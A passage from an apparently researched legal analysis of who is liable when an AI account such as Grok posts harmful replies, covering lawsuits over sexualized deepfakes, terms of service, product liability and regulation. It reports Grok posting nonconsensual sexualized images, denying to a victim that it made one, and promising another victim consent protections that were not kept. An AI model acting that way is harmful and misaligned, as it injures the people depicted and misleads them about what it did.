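The company's rewriting of the user's request could matter most. If a user typed a short request for a bikini picture and the company's system expanded it before the model received it, the model followed instructions the user never wrote. Anyone judging by the request visible in the thread would overestimate the user's share of responsibility.

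In its October defense, SpaceXSI answers the data protection claim partly by saying that it did not determine the users' prompts. British data protection law places its main duties on whoever decides why and how personal data are used, so the company has good reason to present the users as the ones who decided. But the statement covers only what users typed, not what the system added, what it generated or where it posted the result.

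In answer to the privacy claim, the company says it removed the images that broke its terms, including the chloroform video. It argues that reasonable people would understand the ones it left up to be "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible," so Asato had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. This argument would also clear the users, because it implies that an obvious fake breaches nobody's privacy.

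The argument would be stronger in a libel case, where it matters what readers believe. A sexualized picture can humiliate someone even if everybody knows it is fake. The Court of Appeal also said in *McKennitt v Ash* (2006) that information can be private whether it is true or false. But that case was about a book that readers might well have believed, so the High Court would have to extend the point to images that no one thinks are real.

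Asato wants damages, a formal acknowledgment that what happened was unlawful, and an order for "effective and permanent technical measures" that stop Grok from creating manipulated images of her. SpaceXSI says she is not entitled to such an order. Suing the users could not get her those measures, because none of them can change what Grok does for other users.

### What the terms of service can and cannot do

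A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. xAI and the resident can agree that the resident will pay for any trouble a reply causes, but their agreement doesn't remove the food bank's right to sue. Even if the indemnity clause worked perfectly, the food bank could still claim its whole loss from xAI, which would then have to seek the money from the resident.

If the harmed person is also a user, the platform's terms can make suing harder. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York in January over sexualized Grok images of her. Fortune (2026) reports that xAI countersued almost immediately because its terms required her to sue in Texas. xAI argued that she had accepted those terms by prompting Grok to delete the images, according to *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue*. Her lawyers called a separate xAI suit against her in Texas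 "jurisdictional bullying" in a filing summarized on Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026).

On June 23, the New York court enforced the Texas clause. St. Clair had conceded that she had seen the terms, according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* (2026). The food bank has an account on X, so it could face a similar clause. The clause would affect where the food bank has to sue, and possibly its legal costs, but not who is responsible for the post.

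Someone who has never used the service is in a better position. In a proposed class action in San José over Grok images, xAI argued that three plaintiffs who use X had accepted its Texas clause by clicking "Got it" on a notice about new terms. The fourth is not alleged to be an X user, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). She says her father used Grok to alter pictures of her as a minor. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that the judge declined on September 28 to pause the case or move it to Texas.

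The terms may not bind users either. On August 13, 2026, in *Skaggs v. X.AI*, Judge Beth Labson Freeman of the federal trial court for Northern California refused to send a Grok user's privacy suit to Texas because xAI had not shown him its terms clearly enough. The notice on the sign-up page was in small gray type at the very bottom of a black screen. Above it, just under the sign-up buttons, was a line for people who already had an account, and a new user had no reason to read past that line. xAI said the notice on the chat page was directly beneath the box where users type, but Freeman found only empty space there.

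Judge Noël Wise of the same court adopted this reasoning on October 22 in *Rose v. X.AI*, a dispute over automatic subscription renewals. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force Arbitration in SuperGrok Auto-Renewal Class Action* (2026) explains that the sign-up page was identical and that Wise refused to send the case to private arbitration. Neither ruling concerned the indemnity clause, but that clause is part of the same terms, and a user who never agreed to them has not promised indemnity. Harwood could try this argument, although the Texas court does not have to follow the California judges.

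These rulings will probably have limited effect. Goldman, in *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, calls the page's faults easily avoidable, and a compulsory checkbox would probably fix them for new users. Courts elsewhere have ruled both ways on online terms. Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026) describes one federal appeals court that held a customer to them and another that refused to because the link was too hard to notice.

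The resident in the food bank case may never have seen either Grok page, since tagging the account takes only an X account. A company that wanted to hold the resident to a contract might have to rely on X's own terms, which courts have been more willing to enforce. *Twitter's TOS Formation Upheld* (Goldman, 2025) discusses a man who had signed up through Google and still had to accept X's choice of a Texas court, a result Goldman found unsurprising.

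A valid contract might still not make the requester pay for the company's own carelessness. Since 1987, the Texas Supreme Court has required parties who want indemnity for their own negligence to write that specifically into the clause. The clause quoted in the Harwood complaint is very broad but never mentions xAI's negligence. If Texas law applies, xAI may have trouble using the clause where a jury finds that poor safeguards contributed to the harm.

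Henderson and Lemley (2025) advise policymakers not to take AI companies' terms at face value before courts have tested them. They would rather have legislatures distinguish good uses from bad ones, but admit that this leaves developers with fewer tools against misuse.

### When both are liable

Under American libel law, everyone who takes a responsible part in publishing a false statement can be liable for it, but courts judge each person's fault separately. So the requester, the operator, both or neither may be liable for a single reply. Suppose a resident orders the account to say that the mayor took bribes, knowing that this is false. The resident acted with actual malice, but the operator, which had never heard of the accusation, probably did not, so the mayor would have a case only against the resident. If the model had instead made up the accusation in answer to an open question, the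 mayor might have no libel case against anyone.

When the requester and the operator are both liable, they have to divide the loss under rules that vary by state. Suppose a food bank lost $20,000 in donations after someone ordered an AI account to accuse it of fraud, and a jury put 70% of the fault on the requester and 30% on the operator.

Under **joint and several liability**, the food bank can collect the full $20,000 from either the operator or the requester. If the operator pays it all, it can demand the requester's $14,000 share through a claim called contribution. In states that have replaced this rule with **several liability**, each pays only its own share. The food bank gets $6,000 from the operator and has to collect the rest from the requester, so it bears the loss if the requester has no money. Many states also deny contribution to someone who caused the harm on purpose, so a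 requester who knowingly spread a lie and paid the full amount might get nothing back from the operator.

A valid indemnity clause would replace the jury's division between the operator and the requester. The operator could recover from the requester everything it paid, plus its legal fees, which may well exceed $20,000 in a libel case.

English courts divide a shared loss as is just and equitable, given how far each party was responsible for the damage. If Asato wins damages, SpaceXSI could in principle ask the users who prompted the images to contribute, provided they would also have been liable to her.

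In practice, victims have good reasons to sue the operator first, because it is easy to find and can pay. The requester may be an anonymous account whose owner the food bank could identify only with a court's help. Afterwards, the operator's right to recover $14,000 from the requester is worth little if finding and suing that person costs more.

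## Can a harmful post be treated as a defect in a product?

Several people whose photographs Grok altered have made claims directly against its operator, xAI. They accuse xAI of publishing the pictures and also of building an unsafe product. No court has ruled on the product argument for an AI account. It looks fairly strong for sexualized pictures and weak for a false sentence such as the one about the food bank's fine.

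### Why plaintiffs go after the design

Libel law fits these pictures badly, because viewers often know they are fake and nobody at xAI looked at them before the account posted them. A product claim is about decisions that people at the company made, such as launching the feature without a certain filter or having the account post its results in public. Thousands of people can also rely on much the same evidence, because every picture came from the same feature.

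Product claims first became popular as a way around Section 230, as in the Snapchat speed filter case. *Should AI companies be held liable for deepfakes?*, an ABA Journal article, quotes a Toronto lawyer, David Himelfarb, who thinks the old defense of merely hosting users' content "is falling apart." After *Bouck*, plaintiffs may not need a product claim to get around Section 230 when a company's own model generates the text or pictures, but a design claim gives them another argument if a judge rules that Section 230 still applies.

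Plaintiffs have had some success with this approach against social media companies. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a minor, and on June 9, 2026, the trial judge let the verdict stand. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* quotes the judge as finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content found on the platform." Meta expects to win on appeal. The judge's reasoning is harder to apply to an AI account, because a public reply does harm through its content, while endless scrolling can harm a teenager whatever the posts are about.

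### Design defect, failure to warn and negligence

Plaintiffs mostly use three claims:

- A **design defect** is a flaw in how a product was designed that makes it unreasonably dangerous. Liability is usually strict, so the plaintiff does not have to prove that the company was careless.
- **Failure to warn**, which some complaints call a marketing defect, means that the company did not tell people about a danger it knew or should have known about.
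- **Negligence** requires proof that the company was careless, but it applies whether the company supplied a product or a service.

Courts often judge design defects with a risk-utility test, weighing the design's dangers against its benefits and considering whether a safer design was practical. The details vary by state. In New York, the plaintiff must show that the product was not reasonably safe and that its design was a substantial factor in the injury, as Baldocchi explains in *Defective by Design?* In California, since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff who proves that the design caused the injury can require the company to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

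Texas law is harder for plaintiffs. They must prove that a safer alternative design existed, and the state's statute on design defects mentions only personal injury, property damage and death. The clause in xAI's terms that sends disputes to Texas could therefore affect which state's law applies, as well as where a case is heard. The Supreme Court held in 2013 that a court receiving a case transferred under such a clause does not apply the first court's rules for choosing which state's law governs.

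### What Grok posted

*Doe v. xAI*, the proposed class action filed in San José on January 23, 2026, gives the most detailed account of the events. On January 2, a woman in South Carolina posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed. The next morning she found that @grok had posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. According to Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), nothing on the picture marked it as fake. X at first refused to remove it. She kept reporting it several times a day, and X took it down on the third day, after more than a hundred people had seen it. She also complained to Grok, which denied making the picture and claimed it could not generate images. She lost about five hours of unpaid work.

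Three more people have joined her. KQED reports that a woman in Ohio found at least six altered pictures of herself, and a man in New Jersey found two of himself. The fourth plaintiff's claim is over the pictures her father allegedly altered, which never appeared on X, so it does not involve a public reply.

The original complaint has eleven counts, including design defect, negligence, libel, invasion of privacy and public nuisance. It also alleges a manufacturing defect as an alternative, but that claim seems weak. A manufacturing defect normally means that one unit left the factory different from the others, like a bottle with a crack in it, whereas Grok was treating thousands of other people the same way it treated Doe.

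Doe's lawyers list precautions that they say other AI companies take: removing sexual images from the training data, hiring outsiders to try to break the safeguards, blocking certain requests, and checking each finished picture before anyone sees it. They add that Grok should be able to delete its own post when the person in the picture objects. They also claim that several of these measures would each have prevented all the pictures. That claim is too strong, because no filter catches everything.

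They also quote published instructions that gave Grok "no restrictions on adult sexual content" unless other instructions said otherwise. This evidence is useful but less damning than it sounds, because the file they cite appears to be for Grok 4.1's reasoning mode, and the account on X may have run on different instructions. The quoted line also permits adult content without telling Grok to undress real people.

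Ashley St. Clair had sued eight days earlier, on January 15, in a New York state court. MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026) lists defective design, manufacturing defect, marketing defect, negligence and unjust enrichment among her claims. She alleges that Grok depicted her as a child in a string bikini and as an adult in sexually explicit poses. One picture showed St. Clair, who is Jewish, in a bikini covered with swastikas, according to Nolan's *Why Ashley St. Clair … Elon Musk’s ex, is taking on his AI empire* (2026).

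When Ashley St. Clair complained, Grok allegedly answered that her images would "not be used or altered without explicit consent," as quoted in TheWrap's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Ex Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok-Generated Sexual Images*. More pictures followed. A chatbot can write such a promise even if the system doesn't record it or pass it on to the image generator. If that happened here, it supports her design claim, because the product took complaints it couldn't act on.

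The newest case is *Al-Khatahtbeh v. xAI*, filed in the same California federal court on November 18, 2026. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, had posted a photograph of herself in a fur coat and a hijab. Several users asked Grok for sexual versions, and she alleges that the account posted pictures of her in bikinis and lingerie, one with her hijab removed, and others with insults written on her forehead. According to Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), she also says that X responded to her reports by hiding the pictures from her while everyone else could still see them.

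Three of her seven claims are for design defect, failure to warn and negligent design. Her first claim, which doesn't require a defect, relies on a California statute against sexually explicit digital fakes. Under that statute, she seeks between $1,500 and $50,000 per violation, or up to $250,000 if the defendants acted with malice. She argues that a prompt is only "a request for material," and that xAI and X made the material and posted it. She also says that she never agreed to xAI's terms, which could help her avoid litigating in Texas, although X has its own terms.

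Other suits against xAI in California are less relevant to public replies. The Tennessee teenagers' claims rest on laws against child sexual abuse and unfair competition, according to Mealey's *Minors Sue XAI Over Grok’s Alleged Creation Of Illegal Nude Images* (2026). Their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser have since added two plaintiffs and a second defendant, Stability AI, over its openly available image models. In August, an abuse survivor accused xAI of using decades-old images of her to generate new abusive material, as AFP reported in *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026).

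### What the judges have decided so far

All the known rulings in St. Clair's and Doe's cases are procedural. In January, Judge Andrew Carter in New York denied St. Clair's request for an emergency order against xAI, but told the company to explain why he should not grant one later, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal* (2026). In June he enforced the Texas clause.

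St. Clair asked an appeals court to intervene, and Carter refused to delay the transfer in the meantime. Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026) reports his finding that she had not shown her petition about the transfer was likely to succeed. That finding did not concern her claims about the pictures. The appeals court's answer does not appear to have been reported. In Texas, xAI is still pursuing its own contract suit against her, claiming more than $75,000.

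On July 30, Judge P. Casey Pitts let the *Doe* plaintiffs keep their names secret because he found their fear of retaliation reasonable, as Kim (2026) reports in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. In September he refused to pause the case or send it to Texas. Al-Khatahtbeh's case is less than three weeks old. No judge in any of the three cases has decided whether Grok is a product, whether it was defective, or whether xAI has to pay anybody.

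### Testing one safeguard

Suppose Doe's lawyers proposed a rule that, in public replies, the account edits only photographs that the requester posted. The software could apply this rule by comparing two usernames, so it would cost little to implement.

The rule would also block harmless requests, such as putting a party hat on a senator or restoring the colors in a stranger's old family photograph. Those requesters could still use the private app and decide for themselves whether to post the result. Some people would get around the rule by saving a woman's photograph and reposting it from their own account.

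To illustrate the test with invented numbers, suppose that 600 of 1,000 requests to edit strangers' photographs ask for a sexualized picture of someone who has not agreed to it. If 100 of those 600 requesters get around the rule against editing strangers' photographs, the rule prevents 500 sexualized pictures and blocks 400 harmless edits. A jury would probably find it unreasonable to leave out the rule. If only 12 of the requests were for sexualized pictures and two got through, the rule would prevent 10 such pictures and block 988 harmless edits. A narrower filter that blocks only undressing might then be the better design.

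Although CCDH and Fontana et al. counted differently, their figures suggest that sexualized pictures made up a much smaller share after the January restrictions. So a blanket rule is probably much easier to defend for early January than for the spring.

xAI would prefer to have the jury weigh all the benefits of Grok, or at least of image editing. But the plaintiffs are not asking for a world without image editing. The fair comparison is between the feature with the safeguard and the same feature without it.

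The company's January restrictions suggest that it could have acted earlier. But federal evidence rules bar plaintiffs from using a later fix to prove that a product was defective, so that companies are not discouraged from making one. Plaintiffs may still use the fix to show that it was feasible, if the company denies it.

xAI could also argue that such a rule merely moves the problem elsewhere. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, found that people were still making sexualized images through Grok's website and its separate image tool, according to Nolan. That is a real limit on what the rule could achieve. But someone who makes a picture on the website still has to post it, and the rule would at least stop the account from putting it directly under the woman's own photograph.

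### *Garcia* and the chatbot as a product

The most important American ruling on whether a generative AI system can be a product came from a case about private chats. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the app Character.AI, including one from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. She alleged, among other things, that the app did not verify users' ages and that its makers had designed the characters to seem like real people.

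On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in Orlando let most of the claims proceed, including the one for design defect. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, reads the ruling as a rejection of the argument that software can never be a product. But Conway treated the app as a product only so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. She also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

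The case never reached a jury. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, and it does not bind other judges.

### Ideas in a book

Conway's distinction comes from older cases about books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that product liability covers the physical book but not the ideas in it, and that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. The judges feared that strict liability would discourage people from sharing ideas.

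The Ninth Circuit did accept that some tools could count as products. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, and the Ninth Circuit compared such charts to a compass and the mushroom guide to a book on how to use one. It added that software might count as a product if it fails to do what it was designed to do.

An operator would compare a false public reply to the mushroom guide in *Winter*. The food bank could answer that Putnam neither wrote nor edited the guide, while the operator's own system wrote the reply. This is a good answer to the part of *Winter* about the duty to check facts, but a weaker one to the part about products, because the court would have protected the ideas in the book no matter who wrote them.

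Pictures are also a form of expression, so xAI can cite *Winter* in the image cases too. But Doe objects that anyone could use Grok to undress a stranger in a picture, not that Grok expressed a bad idea about her. In that respect, Grok looks more like the chart than the guide.

Companies also argue that an AI account is a service, because a reply is not a physical good that someone buys. Chambers finds that judges are increasingly unwilling to decide such cases by labels and more interested in how the technology works for the user. If a court does treat the account as a service, the plaintiffs can still sue for negligence.

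It should not matter that Doe never asked Grok for anything. Since *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), strict product liability in California has protected bystanders as well as buyers, partly because bystanders have no chance to inspect the product or choose a safer one.

### The requester and the warning

Someone also had to request each sexualized picture, and xAI can argue that this person caused the harm. Chambers expects AI companies to emphasize user choice at trial, and plaintiffs to answer, "They didn't have to design it this way." The plaintiffs have the better argument when the misuse was predictable. A company that leaves out a safeguard against a kind of misconduct usually cannot escape liability by blaming the person who committed it.

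Berger Montague gives several reasons why xAI should have foreseen the harm. The company had advertised a "spicy" mode. In August 2025, a reporter who asked for images of Taylor Swift received topless videos without requesting nudity. In January 2026, after xAI limited the feature, @grok began answering requests for sexualized pictures with a link to buy a subscription.

Musk has maintained that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, and said in January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. His denial did not cover pictures of adults in bikinis. xAI's argument is stronger against a requester who tricked his way past a working filter, as xAI says Terry Harwood did.

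The failure-to-warn claims are harder to understand. A warning would not stop a requester who wants to humiliate someone, and the woman in the photograph is not using Grok. X could have warned everyone who posts a photograph that strangers may have Grok alter it. That warning might have led some people to remove their pictures, but it would have left everyone who posts photographs to protect themselves from a feature they never asked for.

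### Which injuries count

Product liability grew out of cases about exploding bottles and faulty cars, and it mainly compensates people for injuries and damaged property. If the food bank loses $20,000 in donations, its loss is purely financial, and American courts generally do not compensate such losses under product liability.

Doe claims emotional distress, harm to her reputation, loss of privacy and lost time. Courts are often reluctant to award damages for distress in a product case when there is no physical injury. This may be why her lawyers and Al-Khatahtbeh's added claims for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and Doe's also added privacy claims. Both kinds of claim cover such harm directly.

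A court could also hold that the food bank can't avoid the fault rules of libel by calling the false sentence a defect. William Peter Blatty, who wrote *The Exorcist*, sued *The New York Times* for leaving one of his novels off its bestseller list. In 1986, the California Supreme Court held in his case that the constitutional limits on libel apply to any claim about a damaging falsehood, whatever the plaintiff calls it.

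### A European directive and an American bill

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) settles some of these questions. It replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems and software that people use over the internet, so a company can no longer avoid liability simply by calling its product a service. Liability is strict. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove one. The company remains fully liable even if a third party, such as a requester, contributed to the damage.

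However, the directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Personal injury includes medically recognized harm to mental health. According to the recitals, which explain the directive, purely economic loss and privacy violations do not trigger liability by themselves. The directive does not list harm to reputation either, but victims can still sue for it under other national laws, as Campact did in Hamburg.

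A woman who developed clinical depression after an AI account posted a sexualized picture of her might therefore have a claim, but embarrassment and fear of losing her job would not be enough. The food bank would have no claim, even if it proved that it had lost donations, because only natural persons can claim under the directive.

The directive also repeats the distinction from *Winter*. Its recitals state that information is not a product, so the rules do not cover the content of media files or e-books. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result under the old rules in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

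The older Grok account may fall outside the directive at first, because X users could call on it well before December 2026. But a substantial modification can make a product count as new, and AI companies often update their models.

In the United States, Democratic Senator Dick Durbin and Republican Senator Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers in federal court for defective design or failure to warn. As introduced, it also counts financial and reputational injury as harm, so it would go further than the EU directive on the point that matters most to the food bank. It is doubtful that courts would allow such claims over a false statement, because Congress cannot remove the constitutional limits on libel.

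The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber by early December 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless Congress enacts it before then.

### The food bank and the photograph

The two theories lead to quite different cases for the food bank and for a woman whose picture Grok altered.

| | "You said it" | "You built it badly" |
|---|---|---|
| **False sentence about a fine** | The sentence is a false factual claim about the food bank. The hard part is fault. | The food bank must show that the design was defective, not just that one answer was wrong. Lost donations usually don't count. |
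| **Sexualized picture** | Libel is weak if viewers know that the picture is fake. Privacy law and special statutes may fit better. | The plaintiff can name the feature and a safer version of it. The hard part is getting compensation for distress. |

Someone has to check whether the state fined the food bank to know whether the sentence about it was harmful. The same system, working in the same way, could have reported a real fine at another charity, which would have been useful to donors. A rule against unsourced accusations might help, but a jury would have to decide how many true accusations should be suppressed to prevent a false one. Judges are wary of letting juries regulate speech that way.

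People don't need to check any facts to see why undressing a stranger in public is wrong. The operator can anticipate this kind of request and refuse it, losing little of value.

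## What do regulators demand of companies whose AI accounts post?

Regulators mainly want companies to assess a feature's risks before launching it, take certain pictures down quickly and describe their products honestly. A company owes these duties because of the service it runs or the promises it makes, so a regulator can require it to prepare for predictable requests, such as one to undress a stranger in a photo, without deciding whose post the resulting picture is. But some of the laws still depend on who made the post. Most of the laws also help a woman whose photograph Grok altered far more than they help the food bank. As of early December 2026, none of the regulators discussed here appears to have fined X or xAI over a Grok post.

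### The lawsuits by Virginia and Oregon

In January 2026, 35 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states and territories, wrote to xAI about the pictures. According to *35 State AGs Don't Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern* (Singer, Chun and colleagues, 2026), the attorneys general acknowledged that other AI platforms had similar problems and that outside "bad actors" were also involved. But they thought Grok deserved special attention because they saw evidence that it had promoted such images and made them easy to produce and spread.

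Caribbean Life's *AG James targets xAI over troubling Grok content* reports that the attorneys general wanted X users to be able to stop the @Grok account from responding to their posts, or from editing their images when someone else asks. The food bank could have used such a setting to keep the account out of the thread under its own post, but not to stop it from answering the same question elsewhere. According to the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*, the coalition also wanted xAI to act against users who had generated illegal content. So the attorneys general did not think that blaming those users cleared the company.

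Oregon and Virginia, which had both signed the letter, sued Musk's companies on November 23. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, accuses them of advertising both products as safe when they had not stopped Grok from producing child sexual abuse material and sexualized pictures of people without their consent. He says in the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026) that SpaceX "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards." Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, filed a separate but similar case. According to the Free Press Journal's *Virginia & Oregon Sue Elon Musk's Companies* (2026), Virginia had warned the companies in October, and both states want money and court orders.

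The states present the episode as harm to consumers, as the headline of OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) indicates. Consumer protection law in both states prohibits companies from misdescribing what they offer. An attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $25,000 for each willful violation in Oregon and $2,500 in Virginia, and the total could be large if a court counted each misled user as a separate violation.

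xAI and X could argue, as they did in Amsterdam, that a tool is being blamed for what its users did. This argument is weak against the marketing claim. If a company tells customers that its product has effective safeguards and knows that it doesn't, the false statement is the company's own, whoever typed the prompts, so Section 230 should not protect it. The argument is stronger against the design claim, because the companies can say that a requester's crime came between their decisions and the harm. The states would answer, as the plaintiffs in the product cases do, that the misuse was predictable.

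The marketing claim has a different weakness. Rayfield alleges that the companies called their products safe but also promoted the missing safeguards as "spicy mode." The companies could reply that anyone who saw the "spicy mode" promotion was not fooled by the safety claims. That defense would be incomplete, because an offer of adult content does not make clear that strangers can use the feature on other people's photographs, and many X users may never have seen the offer. Both cases are about two weeks old, and no court has tested any of these allegations.

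### Who "publishes" under the Take It Down Act?

The Take It Down Act, a federal law that President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, makes it a crime to publish certain pictures and requires platforms to remove them. Only the criminal provision depends on who published the picture.

The criminal part of the act makes it an offense to "knowingly publish" an intimate picture of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The act covers realistic fakes, which it calls digital forgeries. For a fake of an adult, prosecutors must also show, among other things, that the publication was intended to cause harm or did cause it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the picture shows a minor.

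The act does not define "publish." When an AI account posts a fake nude on request, the requester wanted the picture posted, but the operator's system posted it without anyone at the operator knowing. The requester would probably be easier to prosecute. A general federal statute punishes anyone who willfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it directly, so it may not matter that the account did the posting.

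The word "knowingly" would make it harder to charge the operator. Knowing that an account sometimes posts such pictures may not be enough, much as knowing that a model sometimes invents things does not amount to actual malice. X is more exposed over the pictures that its own software marked as unsafe for work and then published behind a warning, but prosecutors would still have to persuade a court that a program's label counts as the company's knowledge. Goldman raised the same question about *Bouck*.

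The law's removal rules have applied since May 19, 2026. A platform that mainly offers a forum for users' content must give people a way to report intimate pictures of themselves. Within 48 hours of a valid request, it must remove the picture and make reasonable efforts to find and delete known identical copies. These duties cover pictures "published on the covered platform," with no exception for the platform's own AI account, so X could not refuse a removal request by disputing whether Grok or the user who prompted it published the picture. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

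However, the act covers only nudity and sexually explicit conduct, so it would not usually cover an image made in response to "put her in a bikini," the best-known request of the episode. The 48-hour limit would therefore probably not have helped the plaintiff in *Doe v. xAI*, whose altered picture showed her in a bikini.

The rule about identical copies also fits generative AI badly. If another user repeats the request, the model produces a slightly different picture, and the victim has to report it again. The removal duty therefore limits how long a picture stays up but does not require the operator to stop making new ones.

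### An account offered as a fact-checker

The FTC also has an older and much broader power under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something material, meaning something likely to affect what they do. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone. A company must also have a reasonable basis for any factual claim about its product before making it.

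If an operator advertises its AI account as a fact-checker, a slogan such as "seeks the truth" is probably too vague to be deceptive. But "as accurate as professional fact-checkers" can be tested, and existing research only partly supports it. Wack and Warren found Grok almost level with professionals, while Renault and colleagues found it about ten percentage points behind. An operator that cited only the first result would risk making a deceptive claim.

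Advertising the account with the underlying model's test results would be worse. In Renault and colleagues' study, the model did better than the account on X, so even an accurate score for the model could mislead people about the replies they get in a thread.

In 2025 the FTC brought a case against Workado for advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the agency, independent testing found it 53% accurate on general text. The final order prohibits Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence. A similar order would make the operator of an AI account more careful about its advertising, but the account could keep posting as before.

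**Unfairness** covers more conduct than deception, because the company need not have said anything false about its product. The FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Public replies fit the second condition well, because the food bank cannot avoid a reply that someone else requested, and a donor who reads it usually gets no link to check. The third condition is harder to meet, because the same account also corrects false claims, and its corrections persuade people. The FTC would have a stronger case against publishing accusations without any source than against automatic fact-checking as a whole.

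The FTC may be reluctant to bring such a case. In December 2025 it withdrew an order it had imposed a year earlier on Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The FTC now thinks it wrong to condemn a tool merely because people could misuse it, which is the same objection the states face. But an AI account that posts can be distinguished from Rytr's tool, because Rytr's users still had to post the reviews themselves.

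The FTC appears never to have brought a case over an AI account's fact-checking. The food bank could complain to the agency, but as a private party it has no right to sue under Section 5.

### Risk assessment in the European Union

The Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X. Article 34 requires them to assess the systemic risks from the design, functioning or use of their service "and its related systems." The listed risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, minors and victims of gender-based violence. These platforms must assess the risks every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on them.

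Article 35 then requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find. They might redesign a feature, test their algorithms or prominently mark realistic fakes. The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Under these articles, X has to assess the risk whether a picture is the requester's or Grok's, although the hosting exemption does depend on who provided the content. X also has to consider accounts that other companies run on it, such as Perplexity's, because people use X's service through them.

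X has published three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok as a risk, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). In one report, X calls child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rates its spread as low risk. Vergnolle examines how the companies and their systems are connected and concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it.

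The words "related systems" seem to cover an account that X users can call into any thread, even if X argues that a separate company provides Grok. Otherwise, a platform could avoid the duty by moving its riskiest features into a sister company. Vergnolle's conclusion is one scholar's reading, though, and the Commission has not yet confirmed it.

The Commission opened its case on Grok on January 26, 2026. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's features before deploying them in the EU. On December 3, Vergnolle still described the case as a test whose outcome was undecided.

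The 120 million euro fine that the Commission imposed on X in December 2025 was partly for misleading blue checkmarks and had nothing to do with Grok's pictures. X is challenging the fine in the EU's General Court, and the US Justice Department applied in September to support the challenge (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The Commission would probably face similar pressure if it fined X over Grok.

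The EU has since banned AI tools for making nude fakes, and the ban took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle doubts that new provisions are the best answer when regulators could vigorously enforce the old ones. That doubt is reasonable, but a ban leaves companies less to interpret than a duty to assess risks, which a platform can satisfy with a poor report until a regulator challenges it.

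The duties in Articles 34 and 35 have also begun to apply directly to chatbots. Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards* reports that the Commission has put ChatGPT on its list of very large services. A smaller AI company that runs an account on X would not itself have these duties.

The food bank would gain little from any of this, because one false sentence about a charity is not a systemic risk. If the account regularly accused people and organizations across Europe of crimes they hadn't committed, the Commission might look into it, but it would aim to change the system, and the food bank would still have to sue to get a correction.

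### When is a bot a "user" in Britain?

The question of who posted is much harder to avoid under British law. The *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) gives social media services duties about "user-generated content," so a regulator first has to decide whether a user generated the post. Section 55 of the Act contains two rules that support different answers for @grok.

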